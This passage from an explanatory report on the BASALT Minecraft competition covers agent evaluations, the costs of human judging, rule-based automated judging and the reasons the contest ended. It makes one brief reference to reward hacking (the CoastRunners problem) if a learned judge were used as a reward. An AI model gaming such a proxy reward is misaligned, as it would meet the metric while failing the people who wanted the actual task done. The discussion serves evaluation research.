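These percentages measure something simpler than the contests did. In FindCave, an agent succeeded by entering a cave or a ravine. In MakeWaterfall, it had to pour out the water and finish with the waterfall in view, but the waterfall didn't have to look good. Ryu and colleagues chose objective criteria to make the comparison fair, but they state none for the pen or the house. The results therefore show which agents could carry out a basic version of each task, but not whether a judge would have preferred Mirror's waterfalls to GoUp's.

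Mirror also took the picture in its own way. Video doesn't show a player pressing escape, so the researchers trained the planner to generate a grey screen at the moment when a player would press it. Either a grey screen or reaching the time limit counted as pressing escape.

The test used the 11 Minecraft worlds from the 2022 contest. Every agent's percentage corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 11, which suggests that each agent made one attempt per world and that each success added about nine percentage points. If so, Mirror had only one more success with action labels than without them in both FindCave and MakeWaterfall, too few to show that the labels helped. Without labels, Mirror succeeded in two more worlds than UniTeam in FindCave and tied with GoUp in MakeWaterfall at four successes each.

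A single score of zero is also weak evidence, since an agent that succeeds one time in five would still fail all 11 attempts about 9% of the time. The zeros for the pen and the house are stronger evidence when combined, because the ten learned entries in the table would have made 220 attempts at these two tasks without a success. Ryu and colleagues write at one point that their planner can solve BASALT's three-to-five-minute tasks without breaking them into stages, but this is true only of the cave and the waterfall. Mirror never completed an animal pen, which also has a five-minute limit.

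The older entrants' results come from their original episodes in BEDD, not new runs, so the dataset was used for comparison as well as training. The new scores fit the judges' verdict in 2022 that GoUp was the best entry on every task except FindCave. GoUp's scripts sometimes poured out the water and left the agent stuck beneath it, whereas Mirror could swim out because its planner had learned from people who did so.

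The comparison with the instruction-following agents is less even, because Mirror had a planner fine-tuned for each task. Ryu and colleagues report that STEVE-1 and the other three agents struggled to follow the task descriptions. These agents' low scores are better evidence of how far general instruction-following had come than of what they might do after training on BASALT's demonstrations.

The researchers tested Mirror on BASALT because rewards for the competition's tasks are hard to specify. They also tested it on older kinds of benchmark, including Atari games and DeepMind Control, a set of simulated movement tasks.

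### A similar idea from 2021

When the organisers announced BASALT in July 2021, they outlined how entrants could use YouTube videos. A team could train a model to predict video from captions, then train a policy to take actions that reach the predicted frames. Finally, the team would write a caption for each task to prompt the policy to do it.

VPT used online video but mapped images directly to actions, without predicting any frames. In a side experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a version on 17,000 hours of captioned video. When given the text "I'm going to collect seeds", the agent collected more seeds, but when the text was about building a house, they saw no convincing sign that it was trying to build one. STEVE-1 is closer to the sketch, since it turns text into a visual goal and then acts to reach it, although the goal is a list of numbers and not a video. Lifshitz and colleagues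 credit the idea to unCLIP, the method behind the image generator DALL·E 2.

Mirror comes closest to the organisers' sketch, with one model that predicts frames and another that acts to reach them, but there is no evidence that the idea came from BASALT. Ryu and colleagues place their work in a line of research on video planning for robots and cite the competition for its tasks. For the last step of the sketch, the organisers had imagined writing a prompt, but Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned a planner for each BASALT task.

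They tested prompts separately on ten simpler goals in two new worlds, with 30 seconds per attempt. The version of Mirror that learned from its own practice succeeded 64% of the time. It chopped down a tree in every attempt and entered a cave in half of them, but it never lit the cave with torches.

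## Difficulty, the cost of human judging, and the end of the competition after 2022

The organisers had planned to make the tasks harder as agents improved, but agents never improved enough, and there was no third contest.

### Problems the organisers reported in 2021

Shah and colleagues openly discussed what went wrong in the first contest. Even on FindCave, the easiest task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people did.

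Success could also depend on very rare actions, so an agent could copy nearly everything a player did and still fail the task. The organisers' baseline agent learned from the demonstrations to walk towards waterfalls, but it seldom made one. In the proposal, Shah and colleagues thought this was probably because players place water so rarely in the recordings. An average waterfall demonstration lasts about 1,700 steps, and pouring the water takes only a few of them.

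Entrants had no quick way to tell whether a change to their agent had helped. In a contest with a reward function, a team can run the changed agent a few hundred times and check the average reward. In BASALT somebody had to watch videos of the agent, and these revealed little if it failed nearly every time both before and after the change. As a partial workaround, the proposal suggested that teams first try a method on a Minecraft task with a known reward, such as chopping trees, and have a program generate the "human" comparisons from that reward. This could expose a bug in the code, but it couldn't show whether the agent made better waterfalls.

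The public leaderboard was meant to help, but the organisers collected too few comparisons to rank agents reliably. They had planned to have entrants compare other teams' agents whenever they submitted a new one, and they held a lottery to encourage more people to take part. The final order was completely different from the one entrants had seen during the contest, so a team that kept whichever version of its agent ranked highest could easily have kept the worse one.

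Shah and colleagues suspected that these difficulties and an awkward submission system kept participation low. The same problems may also explain why only about five teams went beyond the baseline code. The organisers recommended fixing or removing the leaderboard and making the contest easier to join, with better tutorials and more baselines. The introductory track of 2022 was a step towards easier entry.

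### The gap between agents and people

In 2022 the organisers also recorded two human players in the same worlds as the agents, and judges rated the players alongside the entries. The table uses the normalised scores that Milani and colleagues published.

| Task | Best agent | Its score | The two human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | UniTeam | 0.56 | 1.94 and 2.52 |
| MakeWaterfall | GoUp | 1.21 | 1.94 and 2.42 |
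| CreateVillageAnimalPen | GoUp | 0.28 | 2.46 and 2.52 |
| BuildVillageHouse | GoUp | 1.11 | 2.28 and 2.34 |
| Average of all four | GoUp | 0.73 | 2.17 and 2.43 |

On average, GoUp scored 1.05 points above the behavioural cloning baseline and 1.44 points below the weaker of the two human players. The gap was widest for the animal pen. Both players were Minecraft experts from the organising team, so an ordinary player might have been easier to match.

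No one won the $100,000 award for human-level performance on at least three tasks. Milani and colleagues do not say so directly, but the prizes they list total $20,000, the amount AIcrowd had advertised apart from the award. The scores also show that no agent came close to earning it.

### What the judging cost

In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues estimated that paying judges would cost about $100 per submission. At that rate, judging all 271 submissions would have cost about $27,000, more than twice the $11,000 in prize money that AIcrowd announced. The organisers therefore paid judges only for the final ranking, so the public leaderboard had to depend on entrants and volunteers.

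Judging also took longer than planned. The organisers had allowed two weeks for it in 2021, but they could not announce the winners until about a week before the conference workshop, even though they had fewer entries than expected and no live feedback to supply during retraining. Shah and colleagues recommended allowing three months in future. In 2022 judging ran from November into January, so the organisers had only preliminary results to present at the conference, according to NeurIPS's *Competition results and highlights* (2022).

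In 2021, judges called 80% of comparisons between agents a draw. In 2022 they called 37% a draw, with rates ranging from 28% for FindCave to 44% for CreateVillageAnimalPen. More draws make judging more expensive, because it takes an average of five comparisons to get one winner at the 2021 rate and fewer than two at the 2022 rate.

Milani and colleagues point out that the fall may come from a change of judges, though it could also mean that agents had become easier to tell apart. A small group of hired contractors judged the 2021 contest. The 2022 judges were 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. They had to pass a Minecraft quiz and explain every choice in at least 100 characters, which may have made them watch more closely. The 2022 field also included the two experts and an agent that acted at random, and judges would have easily told these from the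 other entries.

BEDD makes it possible to work out what judging would cost a researcher with a new agent. It contains 3,049 comparisons of 17 agents, counting the two people. These took 273 hours, or about 5.4 minutes each. Every comparison involves two agents, so the average agent took part in

2 × 3,049 / 17 ≈ 359 comparisons.

Giving a new agent the same number would take 359 × 5.4 minutes, or about 32 hours. A researcher might need fewer, since the other agents already have ratings, but would have to start again with each new version of the agent.

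Milani and colleagues spent $14,849 on the 2022 judging, slightly more than the $14,000 that the top three teams won. That is about $4.90 per usable comparison, or $1,750 for 359 comparisons. They paid judges $3.75 per comparison, expecting each to take 15 minutes and intending a wage of $15 an hour, but the judges worked so quickly that they earned nearly $44 an hour. If judges were paid $15 for each hour they worked, judging a new agent would cost about $480 plus the platform's fees. Many research groups could afford this for a final test, but not to check every small change, as entrants had needed to do in 2021.

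Even with all these comparisons, the organisers could not measure progress from one year to the next, because each score is relative to that year's field. Suppose three agents have ratings of 20, 25 and 30, so the middle agent is average and scores zero. If an expert with a rating of 45 joins, the average rises to 30 and the middle agent's score becomes negative, although it plays as before.

Something similar seems to have happened in 2022. The 2021 scores average zero across the ten teams and the baseline. The published 2022 scores average close to zero only if the two people are included, and their high ratings pushed every agent's score down. The original TrueSkill ratings can't be compared across years either, because they also come from comparisons within a single year. Milani and colleagues report that agents performed better in 2022, but judges would have had to compare old and new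 agents directly to confirm this.

### What human judges noticed

Shah and colleagues expected human judging to be expensive and noisy, but called it an "unavoidable evil" for tasks that lack a formal specification.

The 2022 judgements support their view. Besides choosing the better agent, judges answered questions about particular parts of each task. On MakeWaterfall, Milani and colleagues found that GoUp created waterfalls about as often as people but did badly on everything else, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. A test that checked only for a waterfall would not have detected these failures.

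The house task shows the same problem. In 2022 the judges rated GoUp's houses well below those of the two people, but its 91% success rate in the October 2026 results makes it look almost human.

Judges' detailed answers can also help locate a fault. GoUp often failed to find a cave, but judges thought it searched reasonably well and reached areas where caves were likely. Milani and colleagues concluded that its cave detector might be the weak point.

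BEDD reduces the amount of human judging needed because researchers can reuse the old verdicts. It includes the agents' recordings, the judges' answers and software for collecting new answers, so a researcher needs judges only for comparisons that involve the new agent. The estimate of 32 hours assumes this reuse. Without BEDD, the researcher would also have to repeat the original 273 hours. New judges may have different standards from those of 2022, which would make old and new verdicts harder to combine.

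### Replacing judges with programs

Several later projects used software to score agents. MineDojo used a trained network for its creative tasks, and Ryu and colleagues used simple objective criteria for Mirror. *MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used rules that AI agents wrote for each task and people then checked. The benchmark has 813 Minecraft tasks for testing AI models that can process both images and text. Each task has one or more milestones, and a program checks the game state to see whether the agent has reached them. A rule might require the agent to be carrying a certain item or to have entered a particular area.

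These rules made a much larger test practical. Ju and colleagues ran 18 models on the 813 tasks, a total of 14,634 attempts. Judging each attempt once, in pairs and at the same speed as in BEDD, would have taken people about 650 hours. People still had to review the tasks, and they rejected 22% of those the AI agents had produced. But they only needed to review each task once, however many models the researchers tested.

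Reviewers rated one model's attempts on a five-point scale to test whether the rules matched human opinion. Their average rating was close to 4 for attempts that reached every milestone and below 3 for those that reached none. Ju and colleagues call the rules a reliable proxy for human judgement, but this evidence is fairly weak. Averages can hide many disagreements about individual attempts, and the comparison covered only one model. The tasks also have clear end states, such as a pen containing two sheep, which are much easier to check with a rule than whether a house suits its village.

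An automated judge trained on people's verdicts might handle questions of taste better. Milani and colleagues proposed such judges for quick feedback during development but still wanted people to make the final judgement. Researchers could use BEDD for a simple test of an automated judge by showing it the same pairs of videos the human judges saw and counting how often its verdicts match theirs.

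A high score on this test would be encouraging but not enough. Most agents in BEDD performed badly, so a program could score well by recognising competent play and still be unable to choose between two good houses. The CoastRunners problem would also return if developers used the program's ratings as a reward.

### Why there was no third contest

The organisers do not appear to have explained publicly why they stopped. The last activity in the second contest's forum, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), was on 3 November 2022 and concerned the choice of submissions for final judging. In their 2023 retrospective, Milani and colleagues still gave advice for future competitions. When they released BEDD that December, they referred to "the completion of two years of BASALT competitions" and offered the tasks as a benchmark.

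Any explanation of why the competition ended is therefore an inference, even where it rests on documented facts. The explanations with the most evidence are the move to a benchmark and the loss of a funder.

Milani and colleagues turned BASALT into a benchmark by publishing the data, fixing the test worlds and setting common rules, so that researchers could test an agent without waiting for a contest. They also wrote that they did not intend to add more data. They may have meant the benchmark to replace the contest, or they may equally have decided to stop for some other reason and wanted their data to remain useful.

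The competition also lost a funder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month judging began. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the exchange's founders, helped to pay for that year's prizes, computing and judging, along with Microsoft and Encultured AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had recommended $70,000 for the first contest, and Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2021) lists the grant under July 2021. Milani and colleagues do not name Open Philanthropy among the funders for 2022.

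The organisers may then have lacked the money for a third contest, but this is only an inference. They finished the judging after FTX collapsed, and the costs they reported were modest: $20,000 for prizes, about $14,800 for judging and a budget of $10,000 for hired demonstrators. The total of about $45,000 is well below Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant, although it excludes computing and the organisers' own time.

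The workload was heavy, as the late results in both years show. For the second contest, the organisers also inspected code, retrained the finalists' agents and removed 417 poor answers from the judging data. Nobody has said that the workload discouraged them, and they ran the contest again in 2022 after a similar experience in 2021.

Job changes are a weaker explanation. Anssi Kanervisto moved from the University of Eastern Finland to Microsoft Research between the two retrospectives, but he kept working on BASALT and helped produce BEDD. Rohin Shah was already at DeepMind when he led the first contest.

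The difficulty of the tasks may have contributed to the competition's end, though this is also an inference. The original four tasks were still unsolved after two years, so a third contest would probably have had to repeat them or replace them with easier ones.

Research on human feedback was also moving towards language models. Milani and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely used human feedback to train large pretrained models outside language. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model it had trained with human feedback, while judges were still rating the 2022 agents. In an online discussion of alignment benchmarks, one commenter said that most researchers who had studied how AI can learn human values had left video games for language models. This shift had not yet reduced interest in BASALT, since more teams entered in 2022 than in 2021. No organiser has given it as a reason for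 ending the competition.
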